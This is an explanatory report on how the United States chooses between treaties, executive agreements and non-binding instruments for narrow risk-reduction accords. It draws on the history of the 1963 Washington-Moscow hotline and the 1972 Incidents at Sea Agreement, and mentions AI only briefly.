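# Executive agreements and ratified treaties for narrow United States risk-reduction accords, and what the choice means for AI

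## What legal forms can a United States commitment take, and who chooses?

The United States can make a commitment to a foreign government in several legal forms. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Some other forms need an ordinary act of Congress, and others need only the president's decision. The form determines who must approve the commitment, and it may also affect how quickly the commitment takes effect and how long it lasts.

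The choice of legal form came up repeatedly in Cold War dealings between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments made arms control accords, which limit weapons, and risk-reduction accords, which do not limit weapons but are meant to prevent accidents, misreadings and escalation through communication, notification or rules of conduct. A 1963 memorandum set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft should behave near one another. Both accords took effect on signature, without a Senate vote.

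Two other accords of the same years had to wait for the Senate: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, gives both as examples of arms control by treaty. All four accords bound the United States under international law, so whether an accord was binding cannot explain their different forms. The question of form has since come up for AI too. The State Department has treated a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI as a non-binding instrument, according to *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a paper by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress.

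### The four forms

In international law, "treaty" means any binding agreement between states, but in American usage, which this report follows, it means only one that the president ratifies after the Senate has given its advice and consent. Any other international agreement that binds the United States is an executive agreement. Executive agreements differ in where the president gets the authority to make them.

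| Form | Who must approve | Binding under international law? | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | Yes | The text, before the Senate votes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Congress, by an act passed before or after the negotiation, and the president | Yes | The text and the stated legal authority, in monthly reports |
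| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The text and the stated legal authority, in monthly reports |
| Non-binding instrument | The president or an agency | No | The text and the stated legal authority, but only if the instrument "qualifies" |

The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. The Senate votes on whether to consent, and its consent allows the president to ratify but does not oblige him to. Senators can attach reservations and other conditions, and a president who will not accept them cannot ratify. Most modern treaties enter into force only after the president has ratified and the governments have exchanged or deposited their instruments of ratification. The confusion comes partly from the Senate's own language. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* describes senators voting on a "resolution of ratification",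 and the Senate rule on treaties, which the Government Publishing Office (GPO) reproduces in its manual of Senate procedure, refers to a treaty laid before the Senate "for ratification".

The other error is that executive agreements are mere handshakes. Under international law they bind the United States exactly as treaties do. They are also the normal way of doing business: Mulligan cites estimates that they make up more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) puts the share of treaties since the Second World War era below 7 percent. The error probably comes from lumping executive agreements together with non-binding instruments, which also come out of the executive branch without a Senate vote. (Whether American courts would enforce an executive agreement at home is a separate matter.)

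Congressional-executive agreements date from 1792, when the Second Congress let the postmaster general arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices. That act authorised agreements in advance, and most congressional-executive agreements still work this way. In other cases the president negotiates first and Congress approves the result, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement and the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 on strategic offensive arms. Either way, a simple majority in each house is enough to pass the act. A treaty goes only to the Senate but needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it when all 100 are there.

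A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's constitutional powers. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, lists four such powers: to represent the nation in foreign affairs, to receive ambassadors and recognise governments, to command the armed forces, and to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. It also says that the agreement must not conflict with legislation that Congress has validly enacted. One well-known example is the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. More recent examples in the Congressional Research Service's 2026 list include a security agreement with Ukraine and an agreement with Italy on protecting classified information.

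Presidents use this power often, but its limits are not fully clear. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settle claims between countries, relying partly on the president's power to recognise foreign governments. It has said much less about other sole executive agreements. The State Department most often cites a power to "conduct foreign relations", but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Constitution does not mention one. Mulligan reads the cases to mean that an agreement within a clear and exclusive presidential power may stand even if Congress objects. Where the constitutional authority is doubtful, the president's position is stronger if Congress is silent, and the outcome is uncertain if Congress objects.

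Not every agreement fits neatly into one of these categories. A president can also make an executive agreement under an earlier treaty if the Senate consented to that treaty and its terms provide for further agreements. Some scholars, including Harold Koh, argue that a president needs no specific authorisation if he already has the domestic power to carry out an agreement, the agreement requires no change in the law, and Congress has not expressly objected. The Obama administration defended its signature of an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly on such grounds. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith reply that the authority for every agreement must come from the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. If Koh is right, the president can make many agreements that fit none of the traditional categories.

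Non-binding instruments create no obligation under international law, but they can carry moral and political weight. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states made commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. The executive branch claims the authority to make such commitments without congressional approval. The Senate has contested the scope of that authority since at least 1969, when it passed a resolution, without legal force, declaring that a national commitment, defined to include a promise of military help, required a treaty or legislation.

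Whether an accord is legally binding depends on its content, not its title. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), officials must consider whether the parties intended to bind themselves legally and whether the undertakings are precise enough to judge performance. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is not precise enough. A memorandum of understanding, an exchange of letters or a set of agreed minutes may or may not be binding, which is why a "memorandum" could create a binding duty to keep a hotline running.

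### Who picks the form

The Constitution provides for treaties but does not mention executive agreements, so it offers no test for which accords need which form. In practice the executive branch decides, through the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, which codifies a 1955 departmental circular.

An official who wants to negotiate or sign a binding agreement sends a memorandum to the Secretary of State, or to someone acting for the Secretary, and asks for authority. With it go the draft text, if there is one, and a legal memorandum that must discuss the authority for the recommended type of agreement. The negotiators may not sign until approval arrives. In choosing the form, officials weigh eight factors:

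- how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation;
- whether the parties intend it to affect state laws;
- whether it can take effect without further legislation;
- past American practice with similar agreements;
- what Congress prefers;
- how much formality the parties want;
- how long the agreement will last, how urgent it is, and whether a routine or short-term agreement would be desirable;
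- general international practice.

The State Department assigns no weights to these factors, and they can easily favour different forms. A crisis communications link with a nuclear rival needs little or no new law, does not affect state law, and is something the parties will probably want soon, all of which favours an executive agreement. But a link meant to prevent nuclear war also bears on risks to the whole nation, and the parties may want it to last indefinitely, which favours a treaty. An official could make a reasonable case for either form, though the case for an executive agreement would be easier to make. It would also become easier with each link set up without a Senate vote, because past practice is itself a factor.

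When the form of an agreement is in doubt, the State Department's lawyers for treaty affairs look at the question first. If they think it serious, the Legal Adviser's office consults the officials who deal with Congress, and the Secretary decides any question that remains unresolved. In 1978 the Senate passed a resolution asking presidents to seek the advice of its Foreign Relations Committee on the form of agreements, and the department later revised its procedure to provide for consultations with congressional leaders and committees "as may be appropriate". The department decides what is appropriate, and the procedure gives Congress no veto over the choice of form.

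Circular 175 applies only to binding agreements, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. An agency can therefore avoid the procedure by choosing a non-binding instrument, which it can conclude without the State Department's specific authorisation. The decision whether to bind the country comes before the eight factors are considered, and it receives less scrutiny than the later choice between a treaty and an executive agreement.

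Whether the forms are interchangeable is an old constitutional dispute. It is mostly about whether a president who doubts that two-thirds of the Senate would approve a treaty may always use a congressional-executive agreement instead, which both houses approve through ordinary legislation.

Many scholars think a congressional-executive agreement can fully substitute for a treaty. Louis Henkin called it "a complete alternative to a treaty", and Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that developments in the era of the Second World War had changed the constitutional understanding to make it one. The form also has practical advantages. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, notes that legislation gives the House a voice and can approve and implement an agreement in a single step.

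Laurence Tribe argued that the Constitution's treaty clause is the only route by which Congress may approve significant international agreements. John Yoo takes a narrower position. He accepts congressional-executive agreements on subjects where the Constitution gives Congress legislative power, such as foreign commerce, but thinks treaties are necessary elsewhere, including for arms control. Critics of treating the two forms as interchangeable also worry that a president will pick whichever has the better prospects, even though the framers deliberately made treaties harder to pass than laws, in part to protect the interests of the states.

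The courts have not settled the argument and seem unlikely to. When opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement for bypassing the treaty process, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question that judges should not decide. The Justice Department took a broad view of what legislation can do in 1996, advising that Congress can authorise the president to substantially modify American obligations under existing treaties, including arms control treaties.

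This gives little support to the idea that a president acting alone can do whatever a treaty can do. Henkin, Ackerman and Golove were defending agreements that Congress approves. In 1972, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee came close to rejecting sole executive agreements outright while considering the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international code on the subject. The committee proposed an interpretation under which no binding agreement would be valid for the United States unless the Senate had consented to it or Congress had approved its terms by law. The State Department objected, the two could not agree on conditions, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

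### Section 33 and the line around weapons

Congress has narrowed the choice by statute for one class of commitments. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or legislation before the United States takes on certain obligations about its own forces. The provision is now section 303 of the act, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, but most writers still use the old number.

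Originally, no action "under this chapter or any other law" could obligate the country "to disarm or to reduce or to limit the Armed Forces or armaments", except through the treaty power or with "further affirmative legislation". Congress narrowed this restriction in 1994. It removed the reference to disarming, changed "any other law" to "any other Act", and limited the restriction to obligations to reduce or limit forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The two permitted routes stayed the same.

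Section 33 allows limits on forces or arms to be accepted by treaty or by act of Congress, though it is sometimes read as requiring a treaty. The SALT I Interim Agreement went through Congress as an act. On the most natural reading, the provision bars the president from accepting such limits on his own. But the bar applies to action under "this chapter or any other Act", so a president who relied on the Constitution alone could argue that it did not cover him. The older phrase, "any other law", left less room for that argument. It would still be an aggressive reading, because the bar would accomplish little if presidents could escape it by citing their own powers.

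A communications link falls outside section 33 under either wording. To set up the hotline, the two governments had to install equipment and keep it working, but neither had to reduce or cap its missiles, ships or soldiers. A ceiling on missile launchers is a clear example of what section 33 does cover. It limits armaments, and it does so in a militarily significant manner if it keeps the country from building launchers it would otherwise build.

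Rules of conduct are harder to classify. An agreement that warships will keep their distance, or will not aim their guns at one another, restricts what the fleet may do without reducing it. The phrase "limit the Armed Forces" probably refers to size and weaponry, since it stands next to "reduce" and, in the 1961 text, next to "disarm", but it could be read to cover behaviour too. A determined senator could have argued for that broader reading under the 1961 text, because even a trivial limit counted. The argument is weaker under the 1994 text, because a rule about manoeuvring distances would also have to be militarily significant.

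The current section 33 does not define "militarily significant", which leaves some cases unclear. A president might agree to a ceiling well above the number of weapons the country has or plans to have, which would limit armaments on paper but change nothing in practice, at least for now. Or he might promise not to build a weapon that nobody has yet built, and which might turn out to be useless or decisive. Whether such limits are militarily significant depends on a military forecast, and the official who makes it will normally work for the president who wants the agreement. A purely political pledge seems to fall outside the section whatever its military significance, because section 33 applies to action that would "obligate" the United States.

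The Senate has tried to require treaties for significant arms limits. When it consented to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1991, and again with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. The phrase appeared in the 1991 declaration three years before it was added to the statute. The declarations omit the second route, ordinary legislation, which section 33 expressly allows and which senators themselves voted for in 1961. A Senate declaration cannot repeal a statute, but it carries more weight as a political warning, because no act approving an arms agreement can pass without the Senate.

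### What Congress learns, and when

Outside the area that section 33 covers, the main constraint on the president is a duty to report agreements to Congress after making them. Congress created that duty in the Case Act of 1972, after members complained that presidents were making agreements without their knowledge. The original act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it entered into force, but it did not cover non-binding instruments. Congress rewrote the act in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

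The Secretary of State must now report every month to the party leaders in both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees. Each report lists the agreements and qualifying non-binding instruments that the government concluded in the previous month, with their texts, and those that entered into force or became operative in that month. An agreement signed in one month that enters into force in a later one therefore appears twice, and Congress learns of it while it can still object. The State Department must also publish most texts within 120 days after they take effect, with exceptions for classified information and some military matters.

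With each text, the Secretary must supply a "detailed description of the legal authority" for it, including the article and section. Where the government relies on the president's constitutional powers, it must explain why. The explanations so far have given little detail. The Congressional Research Service examined the published statements and found that the department often cites the president's powers and a statute together without saying whether either would have been enough alone. For every non-binding instrument through July 2026, the department has used the same explanation, essentially that the president may represent the nation abroad and choose the form of its diplomacy. The department used it for a memorandum of understanding with Iran, signed in June 2026, and for arrangements with various countries for the removal of foreign nationals.

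A non-binding instrument "qualifies" if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary about it. The Code of Federal Regulations offers factors for judging impact, including the instrument's importance to relations with another country, any new commitment or risk for the entire nation, and the degree of congressional or public interest. The second test lets the minority party make an instrument qualify without the majority's support. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on the detention of people removed from the United States, and the text appeared in the May report.

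An instrument is exempt, and does not count as qualifying, if officials conclude it or carry it out under authorities on which the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely. This is a large gap for risk reduction, because defence ministries typically arrange many of the accords that might prevent a clash between two militaries. If the Defense Department set up a non-binding warning line with a foreign defence ministry under its own authority, neither of the two tests would apply, and even a letter from a committee chair would not bring the line within the act. If the State Department negotiated an identical line under the president's general diplomatic powers, it would probably have to report it.

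The regulation leaves a smaller reporting gap for summit documents. If a document records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials and the government publishes it within 30 days, the State Department will usually not submit it to Congress as a significant instrument. Unwritten understandings are another gap, because the act requires officials to put binding oral agreements into writing but appears to have no such rule for non-binding ones.

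The department has complied inconsistently. GAO found that, of the 311 agreements and instruments the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 reached Congress late at one or both stages. In a sample that GAO checked for publication, the department missed the 120-day deadline about half the time. Under the regulation, failure to follow its procedures, including late reporting, does not affect an agreement's validity. Outsiders may now have some way to press the department to comply. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of a lawsuit by the publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, to go ahead. The suit accuses the department of publishing texts late or not at all.

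Even perfect compliance with the reporting rules would only inform Congress about agreements, without requiring its consent. As a Cato Institute commentary (2026) puts it, "transparency is not the same as consent". This is especially true of accords that take effect on signature, as the hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement did. The advance notice that Congress wrote into the act in 2022 depends on a gap between signature and entry into force, and these accords have none. By GAO's reckoning, an agreement concluded in early November is due in Congress by the end of December. Under the present rules, Congress would therefore receive the text of such an accord one to two months after it began to bind the country, not much sooner than the 60 days allowed in 1972.

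## How did the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement take effect without the Senate?

The hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement each bound the United States from the day an American official signed it. Surviving papers show how the two governments reached each accord and, for the naval one, which legal forms the White House considered. They contain much less about why nobody submitted either accord to the Senate, so any explanation is partly inference.

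### The hotline began inside a draft treaty

In April 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, its outline of a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The outline included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet Union had left the subject out of its own draft treaty, but in July it also proposed better communications, as part of a package that it would not break up. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reproduces a State Department history that describes these proposals. As part of a disarmament treaty, the link would have gone to the Senate with the rest of the text, and it would have had to wait for general disarmament, on which the two sides never agreed.

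The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both governments a reason to agree to the link on its own. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages arrived many hours late, as Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper in Geneva on reducing the risk of war from accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. It proposed several measures, including a link between major capitals, and the United States offered to adopt them together or one at a time. American officials saw no need to specify in advance when leaders might use the link, and suggested only that it be for emergencies.

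The offer to take the measures one at a time probably did more than anything else to determine the hotline's legal form. On its own, the hotline was a set of machines with operating instructions, and nothing about it required a treaty.

The Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, and Kennedy spoke publicly about the planned link at American University on 10 June. On 20 June Charles Stelle, the acting American representative on the Geneva committee, signed the memorandum with his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". He described both governments as having taken that step by signing, and did not mention the Senate or any further approval. Although Kennedy called it arms control, the accord did not fall under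 section 33 because it limited no forces or armaments.

### What the memorandum required, and who could do it

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline is three paragraphs long, with an annex of seven numbered points. The two governments agreed to establish the link "as soon as technically feasible". Each had to make the arrangements on its own territory, keep the link working continuously, and promptly deliver the other side's messages to its head of government.

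The memorandum imposes firm duties, despite its modest title. The United States published it as number 5362 in its Treaties and Other International Acts Series, which includes executive agreements as well as treaties. The library catalogue entry for *Direct communications link* (1963) lists 20 June 1963 as the date of both signature and entry into force.

Most of the annex concerns hardware. Messages would travel over a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as the backup. Each government would give four sets of teleprinter equipment, with a year's spare parts, to the other. The United States would also sell the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Each side would prepare the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and hand them over through the embassies. The United States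 would pay to lease the telegraph circuit from Washington to London, the Soviet Union would pay for the section from Moscow to Helsinki, and they would split the cost of the section in between.

Diplomats, technicians and communications officers could do all of this. The annex left each government to name the agencies responsible for the link and allowed those agencies to settle technical questions directly with each other. The Department of Defense operated the American side of the link, according to a 1977 government paper in the National Security Archive.

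The executive could supply everything the hotline needed except money for leases and equipment, because only Congress can appropriate federal funds. The memorandum does not make the American duties depend on a future appropriation, so officials presumably expected to pay from budgets that Congress had already approved or would approve routinely. Congress could in principle have refused to fund the hotline, but it did not have to vote on the memorandum itself.

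The memorandum also lacks a ratification clause. Governments normally include one when they want a further step between signature and entry into force, so by leaving it out the negotiators made signature enough. They also set no fixed term and no procedure for withdrawal. The memorandum required a president to keep the equipment in working order, but not to send messages over the link, even in a crisis.

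### The upgrades kept the same form

The best evidence of how the White House thought about legal form comes from the first upgrade of the hotline, in 1971. The American and Soviet delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had set up one working group on nuclear accidents and another on improving the hotline, and both groups had drafts ready by the summer. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a White House directive of 4 August, authorised the American delegation to tell the Soviet side that it was ready to conclude "an executive agreement" on accidents without waiting for the rest of SALT. Signature had to await "appropriate consultation with Allies and with the Congress", and Nixon would decide on timing and procedure based on their reactions.

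As in 1962, American officials were separating a small measure from a larger arms negotiation so that the measure could go ahead alone. They had settled on an executive agreement before Washington approved the final text, and they planned to consult Congress without asking it to vote. "Appropriate consultation" might have meant anything from a full briefing to a few telephone calls. But signature was to wait for Congress's reaction, so the administration was probably not trying to hide the accord from it. The directive contains no reason for choosing the executive form.

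The directive concerned the accidents accord, not the hotline. But the delegations had negotiated the two in parallel, and the governments signed both on 30 September 1971, and both took effect that day, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The hotline accord added two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through the Soviet Molniya II system, and both circuits began working in January 1978. The accord left the 1963 memorandum in force except where it changed the terms, so one executive agreement amended another.

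Congress played a larger part in the next upgrade. It used the Department of Defense Authorization Act of 1983 to order a study of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. After the study, Reagan proposed adding high-speed facsimile equipment so that leaders could send each other maps and charts. Negotiators signed the accord on 17 July 1984 after four rounds of talks. It entered into force the same day, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament. Ordering a study does not authorise an agreement, so the accord probably still rested on the president's own powers. The two governments updated it by an exchange of diplomatic notes in 1988, and in 2007 they created a computer network for email between the capitals.

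### Nixon asks how to formalise a naval accord

Diplomats began the negotiations over incidents at sea, but the Navy largely took them over. In March 1968, after collisions and threatening manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, the State Department proposed talks to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Soviet officials seem to have feared that one of their own inexperienced young officers might set off a confrontation, according to McKinney's (2019) review of naval historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*.

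Nixon ordered a preparatory study on 19 February 1971. In the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), he asked officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA to examine the military and intelligence issues, international law and maritime practice, and allies' interests. He did not ask about the legal form of an agreement or the views of Congress.

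John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American side in the first round of talks, held in Moscow in October 1971. The heads of the two delegations signed an understanding *ad referendum*, meaning subject to their governments' approval. The Soviets had agreed to put off the issues that Warner had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected them to insist on those issues before giving final approval, and he recommended a new study before any second round.

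The legal form then became a question. On 4 November Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1971), a member of Henry Kissinger's National Security Council staff, advised him in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* that it was probably in American interests to seek "a more formal" understanding, but that the government should first examine the risks, including those to naval operations and intelligence gathering. A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, passed on Nixon's request for recommendations on how the two sides might formalise an agreement, such as through a "service-to-service understanding, bilateral governmental agreement, etc."

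Both examples were things the executive branch could do by itself. The "etc." leaves room for a treaty, but if Nixon or Kissinger had thought a treaty likely, one of them would probably have named it. Nixon's choice of who would do the study also suggests that he thought a treaty unlikely. The State Department's lawyers normally take the lead when the form of an agreement is in doubt, but Nixon gave this study to a group chaired by a Defense Department official, with a State Department representative among its members.

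The group's report was due on 8 December 1971. Nixon issued a decision memorandum on the talks on 11 February 1972, number 150 in the Federation of American Scientists' list of his decisions. If anyone recorded why the agreement took the form it did, the explanation is most likely in one of those two documents.

The second round was held in Washington in May 1972, shortly before Nixon left for the Moscow summit. The hardest problem was whether to set fixed distances that ships and aircraft must keep from one another. The Soviets wanted them, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. The Soviet negotiators conceded on the understanding that they could raise the matter again, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute by Moss, a historian of Nixon's diplomacy.

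Warner, then Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, on 25 May during Nixon's Moscow summit. Although two navy men signed it, its full title shows that it is between the two governments. Winkler (2016) writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the two men acted on behalf of their presidents. The agreement took the more formal of the options Nixon had mentioned, though he left its operation mostly to the two navies.

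### Rules that a president could order his navy to follow

Most of the Incidents at Sea Agreement consists of instructions that a navy could give its own captains and pilots. Ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching the other side's vessels. Crews could not simulate attacks on those vessels or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots had to approach ships and aircraft with caution, and could not perform aerobatics over ships. The Federation of American Scientists, which lists these terms, notes that the agreement does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces.

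Leaving out fixed distances may have made the Incidents at Sea Agreement easier to defend as an executive agreement. It held both navies to the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, a treaty already in force, and the rules it added were mostly standards of safe conduct. A government lawyer could have presented it as a more detailed version of duties the United States had already accepted by treaty. Fixed distances would have created new limits on where American ships and aircraft could go, which would have given a senator a better argument for demanding a treaty. But the Navy said it opposed fixed distances because ships and aircraft should follow the international rules of the road, and there is no sign that it was thinking about the Senate.

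The Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect on signature for three years and would renew automatically for further three-year periods. Either side could end it with six months' written notice. The two governments also agreed to pass information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and to meet every year to review the agreement.

American officials treated the agreement's annual review as a legal duty. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The Navy's top officer considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, and another admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay in case he wanted one. M. J. Cifrino,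 a legal adviser, objected that the Soviet Union could then claim a breach and demand renegotiation. He also argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. His view prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Cifrino's first objection assumed that the agreement bound the United States even though it had never gone before the Senate.

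The annual meetings could also lead to new obligations. The first review was due to open in Washington on 14 May 1973, and on 22 May the two sides signed a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The protocol took effect without going to the Senate, like the agreement it amended, whereas an amendment to a treaty would ordinarily have gone back there. Although it protected civilian ships, only the armed forces had to change their behaviour, so the president needed no new law to regulate private shipping.

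### Why neither accord went to the Senate

None of these White House papers contains a reason for bypassing the Senate. State Department files may contain one for each accord, in the Circular 175 memorandum that officials would normally have had to submit before signing. Without those memoranda, any explanation has to rest on circumstantial evidence.

The Moscow summit does not explain why the naval agreement took effect without the Senate, because Nixon signed the ABM Treaty at the same summit and that treaty then went to the Senate. The summit gave the negotiators a deadline, and Nixon presumably wanted accords to sign there, but a treaty can be ready for signature by a deadline too.

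Another explanation is that the negotiators wanted to avoid politics. Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the short negotiation to its being a practical discussion between naval staffs, who kept it away from political attention. This plausibly explains why the talks went quickly, but it explains the legal form less well, because a president can still send a text negotiated by naval officers to the Senate. Smith also calls the agreement a "treaty" throughout, in the broad sense of any binding accord, so he does not really address why the United States made it an executive agreement instead of a ratified treaty.

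Secrecy about surveillance may have contributed to the choice of an executive agreement. Many of the encounters happened because one side was watching the other, and Sonnenfeldt wanted any American negotiating position to protect intelligence interests. Senators considering a treaty could have asked how close American ships and aircraft went to Soviet ones, and why, and an administration might well have preferred to avoid those questions. However, no document connects the concern about intelligence with the choice of form, and the Senate can hold closed hearings.

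Precedent is a better explanation, at least for 1972. By then the United States had made the hotline memorandum, the satellite upgrade and the accidents accord with the Soviet Union without a Senate vote. Officials who had just handled the accidents accord as an executive agreement would have needed a special reason to treat rules for passing ships differently. Precedent cannot explain the choice in 1963, because the hotline memorandum was the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement.

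On 19 May 1972, six days before Warner signed the naval accord in Moscow, Ralph E. Erickson of the Justice Department testified about executive agreements before a Senate subcommittee. He was responding to a bill that proposed a new role for Congress in such agreements (Erickson 1972, *Statement of Ralph E. Erickson*). Given this hearing, the Nixon administration is unlikely to have used the executive form merely out of habit, unaware that senators objected to the practice. The hearing does not show that anyone in the White House connected it with the naval accord.

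### What the two accords have in common

The simplest explanation is that neither accord limited American weapons. In Moscow in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed accords of three different legal kinds in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May, took effect at once. The next day, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the two accords, the leaders signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted each side's missile defences to two areas, and the Interim Agreement, which limited strategic offensive missile forces. The ABM Treaty needed the Senate's consent, and the Interim Agreement needed an act of Congress. The president, the adversary and the occasion were the same, so the accords of 26 May were most likely handled differently because they limited armaments.

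Neither accord needed new legislation. Kennedy could have teleprinters installed and Nixon could tell naval commanders how to behave near Soviet ships, because the president already ran the government's communications and commanded the fleet. Congress could have legislated on how warships should behave, since the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces, but there is no evidence in the record that any existing statute conflicted with the agreement. Both accords were most likely sole executive agreements, since the hotline memorandum cites no act of Congress as its authority and nobody seems to have claimed one for the naval agreement.

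The executive's own staff could also carry out both accords. Defense Department personnel ran the hotline, and naval officers followed the rules at sea, exchanged complaints through the attachés and met their Soviet counterparts at the annual reviews. Neither accord depended on state governments or the courts, or required anything from private companies beyond ordinary commercial services. If an American captain broke the rules, the Navy could discipline him under its existing authority.

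These features made an executive agreement possible but did not rule out a treaty. The 1962 American outline had put a communications link in a treaty, and a president could have submitted rules for ships to the Senate if he had wanted its backing. Moss suggests in his U.S. Naval Institute article that the United States and Russia could still turn the Incidents at Sea Agreement into a treaty, which would need the Senate's consent.

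## How much time did the executive form save?

Governments negotiate and sign an accord, bring it into force, and then put it into practice. Legal form directly affects only the time between signature and entry into force. It might also affect the negotiation if the negotiators expect trouble in the Senate, but showing that requires separate evidence.

The executive agreements in the table below had no wait, while the treaties took from two months to 16 years. For some accords, the table shows the wait only up to the last step before entry into force, usually the Senate's consent, so the full wait was at least that long.

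| Accord | Form | Signature | Later step | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | Executive agreement | 20 June 1963 | In force 20 June 1963 | 0 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Treaty | 5 August 1963 | In force 10 October 1963 | 66 |
| Accidents accord | Executive agreement | 30 September 1971 | In force 30 September 1971 | 0 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Executive agreement | 25 May 1972 | In force 25 May 1972 | 0 |
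| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Senate consent 3 August 1972 | 69 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Congressional-executive agreement | 26 May 1972 | Act of Congress 30 September 1972 | 127 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Treaty | 3 July 1974 | In force 11 December 1990 | 6,005 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Treaty | 28 May 1976 | In force 11 December 1990 | 5,310 |
| Second hotline upgrade | Executive agreement | 17 July 1984 | In force 17 July 1984 | 0 |
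| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Senate consent 27 May 1988 | 171 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | 24 March 1992 | Senate consent 6 August 1993 | 500 |
| New START | Treaty | 8 April 2010 | Still before the Senate on 9 December 2010 | More than 245 |

Most of the treaty dates come from the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study for the Senate. The dates for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, come from the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The dates for New START, a later treaty limiting strategic arms, come from *Treaty Ratification During Lame Duck Sessions* (Spalding and Leutheuser, 2010).

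Nixon signed the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty on the same day, so their approval times are easy to compare. The Interim Agreement needed only simple majorities, but Congress took almost twice as long to approve it as the Senate took to consent to the ABM Treaty. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a lower voting threshold does not always make approval faster. The executive form saves time when an agreement needs no vote.

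Treaties that don't limit weapons can also wait a long time for Senate consent. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and the Senate consented to it 500 days after signature. The president took 141 of those days to submit the text.

### What a Senate vote would have added in 1963 and 1972

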